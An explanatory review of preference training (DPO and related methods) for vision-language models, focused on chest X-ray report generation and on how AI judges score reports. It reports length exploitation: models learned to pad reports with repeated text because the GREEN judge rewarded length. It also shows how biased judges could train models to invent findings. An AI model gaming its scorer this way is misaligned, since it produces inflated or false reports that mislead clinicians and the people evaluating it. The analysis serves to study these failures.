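Hein and colleagues also checked whether training on reports had damaged the models' other skills. They tested the models on six tasks, including recognising the angle of an X-ray, identifying diseases and answering questions about an image. CheXagent's average accuracy was 76.0% before training and between 75.4% and 76.2% after it, depending on the method. CheXagent-2's average stayed at 82.2%, although its accuracy at answering questions fell from 83.2% to 80.5% with GREEN as judge.

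All of these report scores compare the model's text with a radiologist's reference, as the judges did when building the pairs. If references tend to leave out a certain finding, training discourages the model from mentioning it, and the model then scores better for leaving it out. A radiologist looking at the images could catch this, but the only such check involved one radiologist, three X-rays and 18 reports. In one case, CheXagent-2 had reported an opacity in a patient whose lungs were clear. After DPO with GREEN, the model no longer reported it, but after DPO with BERTScore, it still reported a mild abnormality in the same area. Hein and colleagues say the study needs a larger evaluation by radiologists to be complete.

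Better evidence that judged answers add something to imitation comes from reinforcement learning, a different training method. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight reports on each X-ray and scored each report against the reference. Each training step then raised the probability of reports that scored above the group's average and lowered that of the rest. The score was RadCliQ, which combines BERTScore with two measures of medical content. They trained two models this way: Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, and RadVLM, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on chest X-ray data. The table shows their scores on GREEN, a metric that was not part of the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100.

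| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| RadVLM | 29.1 | 32.7 |

Imitating the references added about 7 points, training on reference-judged pairs added a little under 4, and the two gains are very nearly additive. Training on the pairs doesn't replace imitation, since a model trained only on the pairs still writes worse reports than one trained only to imitate the references, at least by this measure.

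### Longer reports, higher scores

When Hein and colleagues first picked training settings by GREEN score, DPO increased the average length of CheXagent's reports from 56 words to 140. The radiologists' reports averaged 58. Most of the added text was repetition, word for word or in paraphrase. This is called length exploitation, where the model learns to write longer answers because the judge scores them higher. The other methods showed it too, with averages ranging from 63 words for ORPO to 111 for a version of DPO with a built-in length control.

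The pairs favored longer reports only slightly. With GREEN as judge, chosen reports were on average 6.9% longer than rejected ones. The formula of Pan and colleagues shows how training can amplify a small preference like this. Hein and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ as low as 0.01, and at 0.05 the exponent $1/\beta$ is 20. If some kind of answer is 10% more common among the chosen reports than among the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its initial likelihood relative to other answers by $1.1^{20}$, or nearly seven. One pass of training stops well short of that limit, but it moves the model in the same direction.

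GREEN's formula, matches divided by matches plus errors, may explain why longer drafts score higher. A draft with three matched findings and two significant errors scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the model repeats two of its correct statements and the judge counts them as further matches, the score rises to 5/7, or about 0.71, with the same two errors. Adding normal findings that happen to be true has the same effect. Repetition raises BERTScore much less, because each word of the reference needs only one counterpart in the draft. Consistent with this, Hein and colleagues saw no comparable link between length and score with BERTScore.

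Their remedy was a length-controlled version of GREEN:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{relative length},\, 1)}$$

Relative length is the number of words in the draft divided by the number in the reference. Suppose the reference has 60 words. A 50-word draft with a GREEN score of 0.5 keeps that score because its relative length is below 1. A 120-word draft has a relative length of 2, so its GREEN score drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and it now ranks below the shorter draft. The correction is crude because it penalizes a draft that adds true detail as much as one that repeats itself, and it doesn't penalize drafts that are too short.

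Hein and colleagues used this score only to select training settings. They lacked the computing power to repeat the training on relabeled pairs, so the preference for length stayed in the data. Even so, the selected settings reduced the average length to 69 words under DPO and 56 under KTO, though some of the problem remained. On the CheXpert Plus reports, the selected DPO model's GREEN score was 30% higher than before training, but its length-controlled score was only 10% higher.

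Controlling the length didn't guarantee better content either. The length-controlled version of DPO reduces the influence of pairs in which the chosen report is longer. With the selected settings, it produced reports of 54 words and raised CheXagent's length-controlled GREEN score by 32%, but average CheXbert F1 rose only from 47.9 to 48.1. The GREEN gain evidently came from something other than longer reports or better agreement on the 14 labels.

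The added length was probably harmless for CheXagent-2, because the model had been writing shorter reports than radiologists do. Its chosen reports were 19.3% longer than its rejected ones, a far wider gap than CheXagent's, and DPO raised its average length from 47 words to 61, close to the radiologists' average of 58.

A judge can also reward brevity. When Gundersen and colleagues replaced RadCliQ with RadGraph-F1, which compares the medical terms and relations extracted from two reports, the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93. RadGraph-F1 rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, but every other measure got worse, including pooled CheXbert F1, which fell from 49.0 to 34.1. With BERTScore as the reward, the average length was 206 characters and all the measures improved.

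### The expert's report as the chosen answer

If the quality of the chosen answer matters most, a radiologist's report, when available, seems a better choice than the best of four flawed drafts. A developer could use this reference as the chosen answer and would then need a rejected answer to pair with it, but no judge to compare drafts.

*RRG-DPO* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, presented at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2025) uses another patient's report as the rejected answer. For each X-ray, a program finds the 20 training reports whose text is most similar to the reference. It then extracts the 14 CheXbert labels from each and picks the report whose labels differ most from the reference's. If the reference has the labels "effusion" and "enlarged heart" and a candidate has "effusion" and "pneumonia", they share one of three labels, so their distance is 2/3. The rejected report therefore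 reads much like the reference but gives a different diagnosis. Preparing all the pairs took under five hours.

The choice of the rejected report turned out to matter a great deal. The table shows how well the reports of one model, EKAGen, agreed with the references on the 14 labels. Precision is the share of reported findings that the reference confirms, recall is the share of the reference's findings that the model reports, and F1 combines the two. (Liu and colleagues calculate F1 differently from Hein and colleagues, so the figures are not comparable.)

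| Rejected report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.456 | 0.367 | 0.380 |
| Any random report | 0.413 | 0.360 | 0.359 |
| A random one of the 20 most similar | 0.445 | 0.425 | 0.407 |
| The most conflicting of the 20 | 0.441 | 0.459 | 0.420 |
| The same, with two extra loss terms | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.443 |

Using a random report as the rejected answer made the model worse than no preference training. Liu and colleagues suspect that such a report is too easy to tell from the right one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) suggests how this could do harm. When the rejected answer is easy to tell apart from the preferred one, the loss is small, but the part of the gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability can stay large and noisy, which destabilises the model. The random-report result qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that the rejected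 answer's quality hardly matters. Their rejected answers varied in quality but all responded to the right prompt, whereas a random report describes a different patient's X-ray.

The extra terms are meant to stop DPO from making the chosen answer less probable along with the rejected one, a particular risk when the two differ by only a few tokens. One term adds a penalty whenever the reference becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. The other applies the same penalty to a copy of the rejected report that leaves out the sentences whose labels conflict with the reference. Much of the rejected report is true of the X-ray, so training should not make those parts less probable.

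As in CheXalign, weaker models gained more. F1 rose from 0.276 to 0.360 for R2Gen, an older model, but only from 0.476 to 0.483 for PromptMRG, the strongest of the four X-ray models tested.

The more obvious pair, with the reference as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one, works less well. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained models on such pairs in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*. The model's implicit score ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one more often, but its answers were hardly more likely to be medically correct. Reference answers are short and structured while the model's are long and explanatory, so the model could tell them apart by style. It also learned to copy the length of the references.

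The starting model correctly answered 47.5% of the open-ended questions in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images. Training it on pairs of a reference and its own answer raised this to 47.8%. With the same DPO loss, accuracy rose to 55.4% when the pairs were built by changing only the medically decisive words in the model's own answer, which kept both answers in the same style. Writing both answers in the short style of the references gave 52.4% on SLAKE, but did better than the edited answers on a second set of questions, where answers are short anyway. Matching the styles of the two answers seems to matter more than which style they share.

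The full method, FIRE-MPO, applies the same idea to X-ray reports. A language model takes facts from the reference and changes at most two or three words per sentence of the model's draft. Training then rewards only the changed words and penalizes drift from the starting model. It also uses copies of the image with the relevant area blurred by noise to discourage lucky guesses. On a collection of chest X-rays, FIRE-MPO raised one model's GREEN score (0 to 100) from 71.6 to 80.7, while ordinary DPO raised it only to 71.7.

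Pan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little from pairing references with the model's own answers. Suppose the model draws a fresh answer to reject at every step. While $\beta$ is small, every pair has nearly the same weight, and the average push against the rejected answers comes to

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

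The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the model cannot make everything it writes less likely at once. The remaining effect of the training is to make the reference more likely, with a mild penalty for drift, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning. In their experiments, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same AlpacaEval scores, 19.0 and 18.7 on one set of prompts and 37.6 and 35.8 on another.

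CheXalign avoids this because its rejected draft is the worst of four, not a random one. It also avoids most of the difference in style, since the same model wrote both drafts. RRG-DPO avoids it too, because radiologists wrote both reports. The problem arises when a pair combines a radiologist's report with a model's draft, though it may be milder for a model that already writes like a radiologist than for the chatty models that Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained.

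### The missing comparisons

Hein and colleagues compared their trained models with the same models before training. They did not train a version on the chosen drafts alone, so their results don't show how much of CheXagent's gain came from the rejected drafts and how much from imitating its own better drafts. They also did not give the starting model another round of imitation on the radiologists' reports. The study covers only two models from one family, with a single training run per setting, and its confidence intervals account for the choice of test cases but not for variation between training runs.

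CheXalign's results support training on reference-based verdicts over stopping after imitation, more firmly for the weaker model than for the stronger one. They don't show how a reference-free judge, which looks at the image instead, would have done on the same X-rays, because CheXalign did not train a model on such a judge's verdicts. The paper compares the two kinds of judge only in a diagram.

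## How do judges that look at the image build pairs without a reference?

Most reference-free judges come from work on everyday photographs, which have no expert descriptions. The procedure is broadly the same as in CheXalign, except that the judge scores the answers against the image instead of an expert's text.

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for working without a reference. Their method can produce preference pairs for any image, including new kinds for which correct answers are scarce or don't exist. They also argue that human labels become obsolete as models improve, while an automatic judge can label new answers at any time.

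A question can also have several good answers. If someone asks for a description of a street scene, one answer may focus on a bus and another on the shops. A judge whose only reference describes the bus would mark down the second answer, while a judge that looks at the image can accept both. Such a judge could also give credit for a true finding that the radiologist's report leaves out. These advantages depend on the judge reading the image accurately.

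### A commercial model rates whole answers

The simplest design has the strongest available vision-language model do all the judging. In 2023 that was OpenAI's GPT-4V. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built this way, with 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images, mostly everyday pictures but also some documents and medical images. An earlier version of the dataset appeared in *Silkie* (2023).

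Li and colleagues had at least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answer each instruction. They gave GPT-4V the image, the instruction, four answers and a scoring guide, and it rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They averaged the three ratings, labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen and discarded ties. This produced 399,400 pairs at a cost of about 0.4 cents per instruction.

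Averaging the ratings lets a helpful answer make up for being partly wrong. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 on the third rating averages 4.33, which beats the average of 4 for an answer rated 2, 5 and 5. In practice, the faithfulness ratings closely matched the helpfulness ratings, and Li and colleagues suspect that the judge's impression of one influenced the other. On 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4V had misread the image.

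Li and colleagues then used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, on the pairs. Its perception score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, rose from 1439.1 to 1539.6, and its score on MMHal-Bench, which penalises made-up content, rose from 2.89 to 3.02. The judge's ratings mattered, because replacing them with simple rules for choosing the preferred answer lowered the MME score. Always choosing the longest answer reduced it to 1333.5, and always choosing the answer written by GPT-4V reduced it to 1210.0. In the second case, the model learned to write detailed answers even when the question required a particular format. Pairing references with a model's own answers caused a similar problem in the medical experiments of Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues.

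The pairs didn't suit every model. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) used them to train LLaVA-1.5, another open model. The share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 48.8% to 40.3%, but its MME perception score also fell, from 1510.7 to 1432.7. A current model would presumably misread fewer images than GPT-4V, which is now several generations out of date, but most of the answers in these pairs would still come from other models and contain those models' mistakes.

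### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, wanted to build pairs without a commercial judge, using an open model that might be no better than the one in training. When they asked such a model for an overall score, human evaluators agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs. When they split the answers into claims and had the model check each claim separately, agreement rose to 96.7%. Their procedure has five steps:

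1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, with the same settings but different random seeds, so that the answers share a style.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20", for example, becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The judge, a vision-language model, answers each question about the image. It rejects the claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
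5. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims. Where two answers have different scores, the higher-scoring one is the chosen answer. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt.

Suppose an X-ray shows only an enlarged heart and small effusions on both sides. The table lists the claims in two invented drafts.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Enlarged (true) | Normal size (false) |
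| Left side | Small effusion (true) | Small effusion (true) |
| Right side | Small effusion (true) | Collapsed lung (false) |
| Ribs | One broken (false) | One broken (false) |
| Score | −1 | −3 |

To rate a whole draft, the judge would have to locate four findings in the image, compare each with the text, weigh the correct ones against the mistakes and choose a score. When the claims are separated, it only has to answer one question at a time, such as "Is the heart enlarged?" The order of the drafts can still be right if the judge makes a mistake. If it wrongly accepts the collapsed lung, draft B's score rises to −2, which is still below draft A's. If it wrongly accepts the broken rib, it will probably do so in both drafts, and the order stays the same.

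A draft C that consisted only of the sentence "The heart is enlarged." would score 0 and beat draft A, because it contains no false claims, although it misses both effusions. As with Zhang's text-only judges that checked only the answer's claims, no question covers a finding that the draft omits. GREEN, with a complete reference, would reverse the order. Draft A would score 3/4 = 0.75, with three matches and one error, and draft C would score 1/3 ≈ 0.33, with one match and two omissions. The judge sees the whole image and could in principle notice what a report leaves out, but the scoring rule doesn't penalize omissions.

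Yu and colleagues keep training from favouring short answers by dropping pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until chosen and rejected answers differ in average length by less than a word. However, a draft can still reach the right length by listing healthy structures while omitting an effusion. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the share of their claims that were rejected instead of the number, but this ranked pairs less accurately.

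In the main experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 using the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as judge. They ran four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and new answers. On Object HalBench, a test of detailed image descriptions, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, slightly better than the judge's own 12.6%. When the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM served as its own judge, its share fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

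A smaller comparison shows how much of this came from splitting the answers. Training on pairs from overall scores left the share at 53.1%, while pairs from claim checks lowered it to 20.6%. The same number of pairs from VLFeedback lowered it to 37.9%, even though its judge, GPT-4V, was stronger. In another test, Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with answers written or corrected by people. The share of descriptions with invented objects was then 25.7% instead of 10.1%, probably because the model learned superficial differences in style.

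In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) later tested the published RLAIF-V version of LLaVA-1.5 on ten benchmarks. It did better than the starting model on open-ended questions (73.1 against 64.8) but worse on six of the ten. The largest drop was from 85.9 to 78.9 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. Perhaps penalizing a model for false claims but not for omissions makes it less likely to confirm that an object is present, although the scores alone can't establish that.

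### Adding image similarity to the model's own scores

Zhou and colleagues did without a judge that reads answers at all. Their method, calibrated self-rewarding, scores each sentence with two numbers that are easy to compute. One is the probability that the model in training gives to the sentence. The other comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The score of a sentence $s$ about an image $v$ is

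$$R(s) = \lambda \cdot \max\big(100\cos(v, s),\, 0\big) + (1-\lambda)\, P(s)$$

where $\cos(v,s)$ is the similarity of the two lists, $P(s)$ is the product of the model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. The model's own probability favours sentences that sound likely, whether or not the image supports them, and the similarity term is there to correct this.

The model builds its answers sentence by sentence. It proposes several openings, scores them, and continues from both the best and the worst. Each answer's score is the sum of its sentence scores, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers. If two sentences have similarities of 0.30 and 0.22, the first term gives them 27 and 19.8 points. $P(s)$ cannot exceed 1, so by this formula it should hardly affect the ranking. It did affect the results, so the actual program presumably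 rescales it.

After three rounds of DPO on about 13,000 prompts, LLaVA-1.5's average score across the benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 72.4, and the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. Scoring with only the model's own probability raised the average to 68.5, and scoring with only CLIP similarity raised it to 67.5. When Wadhawan and colleagues tested the published model, it scored 69.5 on open-ended questions, compared with 64.8 for the starting model, but 61.1 on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial reasoning, compared with 62.1. CLIP similarity measures how well a sentence fits the picture as a whole, which is a much looser test than checking whether each claim is true.

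The two answers in a pair also differ in more than accuracy. Wadhawan and colleagues found that turning the chosen answer into the rejected one takes an average of 97 word changes for calibrated self-rewarding and 62 for RLAIF-V. The average in their own dataset is 6, because a language model makes the rejected answer by changing a few words of a known correct one. However, this again requires a correct answer written beforehand. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) keeps the model as its own judge, but uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

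### Training an open model to judge

Another option is to train a vision-language model specifically for judging. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 113,000 examples on 46,000 images. About 73,000 examples trained the critic to score a single answer and give a reason, and the other 40,000 trained it to say which of two answers is better and why. GPT-4o supplied the single-answer scores and all the reasons. About 25,000 of the comparisons came from GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback, and only about 15,000 came from people. The critic is free to run, but most of its training data came from commercial judges.

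To build pairs, the model in training writes five answers to a question. The critic then compares every answer with every other in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons. If $a_{ij}$ is the score that the critic gives answer $j$ when it appears after answer $i$, the total for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The first sum adds up the answer's scores when it came second, and the other adds up its rivals' scores when they came second. If the critic gives a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes second, the bonus appears four times in each sum and cancels. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form the pair.

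Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, using the critic of the same size as the judge. The model's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions, rose from 90.7 to 100.3, and its MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.19 to 3.91. They estimate that the same labels from GPT-4o would have cost about $690. But when LLaVA-OneVision judged the answers itself, without critic training, the two scores still reached 98.6 and 3.79. Most of the gain evidently came from training the model on its own ranked answers, and the trained critic added a little more.

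The test is also somewhat circular. The critic's training data included scoring prompts from four of the six benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues used to evaluate the trained model, along with GPT-4o's scores for answers to those prompts. A model whose answers the critic rates highly should therefore do well on benchmarks scored by a GPT model, whether or not people would like its answers as much. The critic does agree with people about as often as GPT-4o does. On a sample of 2,000 pairs that people had judged, leaving out ties, the 7-billion-parameter critic picked the same answer as people 72.2% of the time and GPT-4o did so 73.4% of the time.

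Xiong and colleagues also compared several ways of building pairs on the same starting model, LLaVA-1.5. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Source of the pairs | Prompts | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MMHal-Bench | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 63.4 | 1.94 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| Calibrated self-rewarding | 15,000 | 71.1 | 1.96 | 1524.2 | 33.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 33,800 | 72.7 | 3.04 | 1362.7 | 26.7 |
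| LLaVA-Critic | 9,400 | 73.5 | 2.07 | 1500.4 | 32.2 |

RLAIF-V reduced made-up content far more than the other two methods, but it lowered the model's scores on the general tests MME and MM-Vet. The other two barely reduced made-up content and left general ability mostly intact. The table suggests that a judge that only checks for false claims produces a more specialised model. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the training sets also differ in size and content.

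### A judge that makes its own training data

Lin and colleagues built preference pairs without help from people or stronger models. They started with Llama-3.2-11B, an open vision-language model, and had it produce pairs in which the better answer is known in advance.

For open-ended questions, the model describes an image and then rewrites the description to add deliberate errors. The original counts as the better answer. In one example, a downtown of glass skyscrapers 40 to 50 storeys high becomes a quiet suburb of colonial buildings with 10 to 15 storeys. For questions with short answers, such as multiple choice, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common one counts as better and a randomly chosen different answer counts as worse.

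The same model then judges each pair and writes out its reasoning. Lin and colleagues keep the reasoning only if it leads to the expected verdict with the two responses in either order, and train the model to reproduce it. The improved judge then starts the next round. The judge's reasoning passed this filter on 19% of the data at first and 43% by the fourth round.

After four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known verdicts, rose from 38.3% to 53.8%. This was about the same as the much larger Llama-3.2-90B (53.9%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%), but below GPT-4o (62.4%). These were weak judges by today's standards, and random picks would be right about half the time. On pairs that test for made-up content, the judge improved from 30.4% to 51.4%. On a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, its accuracy rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%, and on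 captions of a more varied set of photographs it fell from 58% to 52%.

The majority answer worked better than the true answer for choosing the preferred short answer, partly because more of the majority pairs passed the filter, which gave the judge more to learn from. Lin and colleagues also suspect that a verdict can match the true answer even when the reasoning behind it is poor.

The deliberate errors change details such as numbers and colours but keep the length and structure of the description, so this training does not teach the judge to notice when a description leaves something out. Lin and colleagues tested the judge's verdicts but did not train a model on them, so it is unknown how much the judge's pairs would improve a model.

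### What stands in for the expert in medicine

These designs all target general images, whereas RadRef is a reference-free metric for radiology. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024) adapted several of these ideas to medical training in *MMedPO*, but they kept the expert's text. Its chosen answer is always the correct answer from the dataset, as *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also notes. For a chest X-ray, that is the radiologist's report.

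The rejected half of the pair is either a false answer or a noisy image. For the false answer, the model in training writes several answers, and GPT-4o picks the one that conflicts most clearly with the correct answer, or writes a false one if none is bad enough. For the noisy image, the text stays the same, and noise covers the area that a tool called MedKLIP identifies as most likely to show disease. Training then makes the correct report more probable with the clear image than with the noisy one, which encourages the model to rely on the lesion instead of guessing.

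The substitute for expert judgement comes in when Zhu and colleagues decide how much each pair should count. A mention of "a gallstone in the right lobe of the lung" is false, but so absurd that a model learns little from rejecting it. A clinician could sort such errors from plausible ones. In place of the clinician, three medical language models rate how clinically relevant the false answer is, without seeing the image. One proposes a score, and the next accepts it or proposes another, until they all agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. For pairs with a spoiled image, the weight is MedKLIP's confidence that it has found the lesion. After rescaling, the weight $s'$ multiplies the usual DPO loss for the pair:

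$$-\,s' \log \sigma(\cdots)$$

A pair with a weight of 2 thus pulls on the model twice as hard as a pair with a weight of 1.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, and its accuracy on SLAKE's closed-ended questions rose from 61.3% to 73.1%. On MIMIC-CXR reports, its BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, rose from 10.3 to 12.9. When the model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, the gain was smaller, from 12.4 to 13.3. BLEU measures only shared wording, so these gains don't show whether the reports became more accurate.

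The weights raised scores on all four datasets, but by very different amounts. For pairs with spoiled images, the average report score rose from 19.3 to 25.0 on IU-Xray, a smaller collection of chest X-rays, but only from 7.17 to 7.24 on MIMIC-CXR. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that MMedPO and similar methods apply DPO to whole reports, where the important findings are mixed with differences in wording that have no clinical meaning.

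Zhu and colleagues also tried self-rewarding, which came closer to needing no reference: LLaVA-Med generated both answers in each pair. It achieved little. Recall on SLAKE's open-ended questions fell from 44.3% to 42.6%, while MMedPO raised it to 54.0%. The BLEU score on MIMIC-CXR rose only from 10.3 to 10.8.

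## How well do judges that look at the image use what they see?

Hein and colleagues chose a text-only judge partly because they thought a good vision-language judge was hard to obtain. Better vision would help a vision-language judge avoid misreading the image, but it wouldn't help when the judge reads the image correctly and still picks the wrong answer because it gives more weight to something in the text.

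### Taking the image away

A simple way to find out how much a judge uses the image is to remove it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define the image reliance score as

$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without the image}$$

where accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer as people did. They measured it on two collections of pairs. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs about tasks such as captioning, maths problems and reading infographics. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 harder pairs, on which several small models had failed. Accuracies are in per cent and the scores are in percentage points.

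| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without / with image | IRS | VL-RewardBench: without / with image | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 / 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 / 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 / 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 / 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 / 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 / 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 / 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 / 56.01 | 1.88 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 / 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 / 48.83 | 2.52 |
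| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 / 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 / 44.76 | 2.13 |

The image added about 4 points at most, and two judges did slightly better without it on the first collection. GPT-4o agreed with people 65% of the time based on the wording of the answers alone.

A judge can score low without ignoring the image, because the score is the share of verdicts the image corrects minus the share it spoils. If the image corrects 15 verdicts in every 100 and spoils 14, the score is 1 point even though the image changed 29 verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) criticise the measure on similar grounds in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* and count changed verdicts instead. Four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when a blank image replaced the original, but only 57% when an unrelated picture did. The judges evidently react to the image, but part of that reaction is to whether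 a picture is present.

### Why the fuller answer wins

Zou and colleagues traced the low scores to a preference for informative answers, meaning those that add explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly states that the name isn't visible, and the second gives a name supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the picture doesn't show the name.

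To measure this preference, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering correctness. Its choices matched people's in 91% and 94% of the cases checked. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second, which would be close to 0 for an unbiased judge.

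| Judge (on MLLM-as-a-Judge) | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias | Bias with answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 40.2 |

All three judges did worse than chance when the better answer was the less informative one. Their overall accuracy hides this because such pairs make up only 32% of the collection. GPT-4o was right on 26.3% of these pairs and 85.3% of the rest, which gives the weighted average of 66% in the first table. When Zou and colleagues resampled the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy dropped to around 55%, slightly better than chance.

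Informative answers also tend to be longer, so this could be the familiar preference for length under another name. Zou and colleagues tested that in two ways. They calculated length bias in the same manner, by splitting the pairs according to whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer, and it was much smaller: 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness but no new information, and kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. About a quarter of GPT-4o's informativeness bias disappeared, and the rest remained. A developer who only controls for length would therefore leave most of the problem in place. (Zou and colleagues' own remedy, BIRCH, has the judge write a corrected answer first and compare the candidates with that.)

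People make these mistakes too. Zou and colleagues had to correct many of the human labels before running the tests. One of those labels favoured an answer that counted 27 flags in a street that clearly had more.

This bias would be especially harmful in X-ray reporting. A draft with three true findings and two invented ones looks more informative than a draft with only the three true ones. A judge with this bias would mark the first draft as chosen, and DPO would then teach the model to invent findings. GREEN would count the two invented findings as errors if the radiologist's report was complete.

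### When the judge sees the error and still misses it

In the park example, a judge contradicts its own reading of a picture, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, number or position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. The judge had to choose between the original and altered answers. They also asked the judge directly about the image to check whether it had seen the detail correctly.

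Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong answer in 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of pairs it chose wrongly and had also misread the image, and in 16.4% it chose wrongly despite reading the image correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, these last two figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. So more than half of each model's errors were failures to use what it had read correctly. Park and colleagues call the tendency to make either kind of error perceptual judgement bias. Informativeness can't explain much of this bias, since the two answers differed only in the altered detail. The judges did much better when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, which they could detect from the text.

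Text also seems easier to check against than an image. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted a false statement into a model's reasoning, then gave the model either the image or a written description of the scene that included the relevant fact among details about other objects. Nine of the ten models corrected the false statement significantly more often with the description, and the average difference was 35.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B corrected it 40% of the time with the image and 95% with the text. The models were checking their own reasoning rather than judging someone else's answer, but the result supports the idea of a text-only judge with a reference.

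Persuasive text misleads stronger models too. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 pairs, some of which match a bare correct answer with a long, wrong chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer in 23% of these mixed pairs, GPT-5 in 21% with its thinking mode and 9% without, and GPT-4o in 4%. The test is hard because these pairs come from questions that every model Chen and colleagues used to generate reasoning had failed to answer correctly, so the judges probably couldn't solve many of them either.

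The same judges did well when choosing between two nearly identical answers, one of which contained a planted misreading of the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the version without the error 99% of the time, GPT-5 with thinking 97% and GPT-4o 90%. Both versions reached the right final answer, so the planted error may sometimes have contradicted the rest of the text, letting judges spot it without checking the image.

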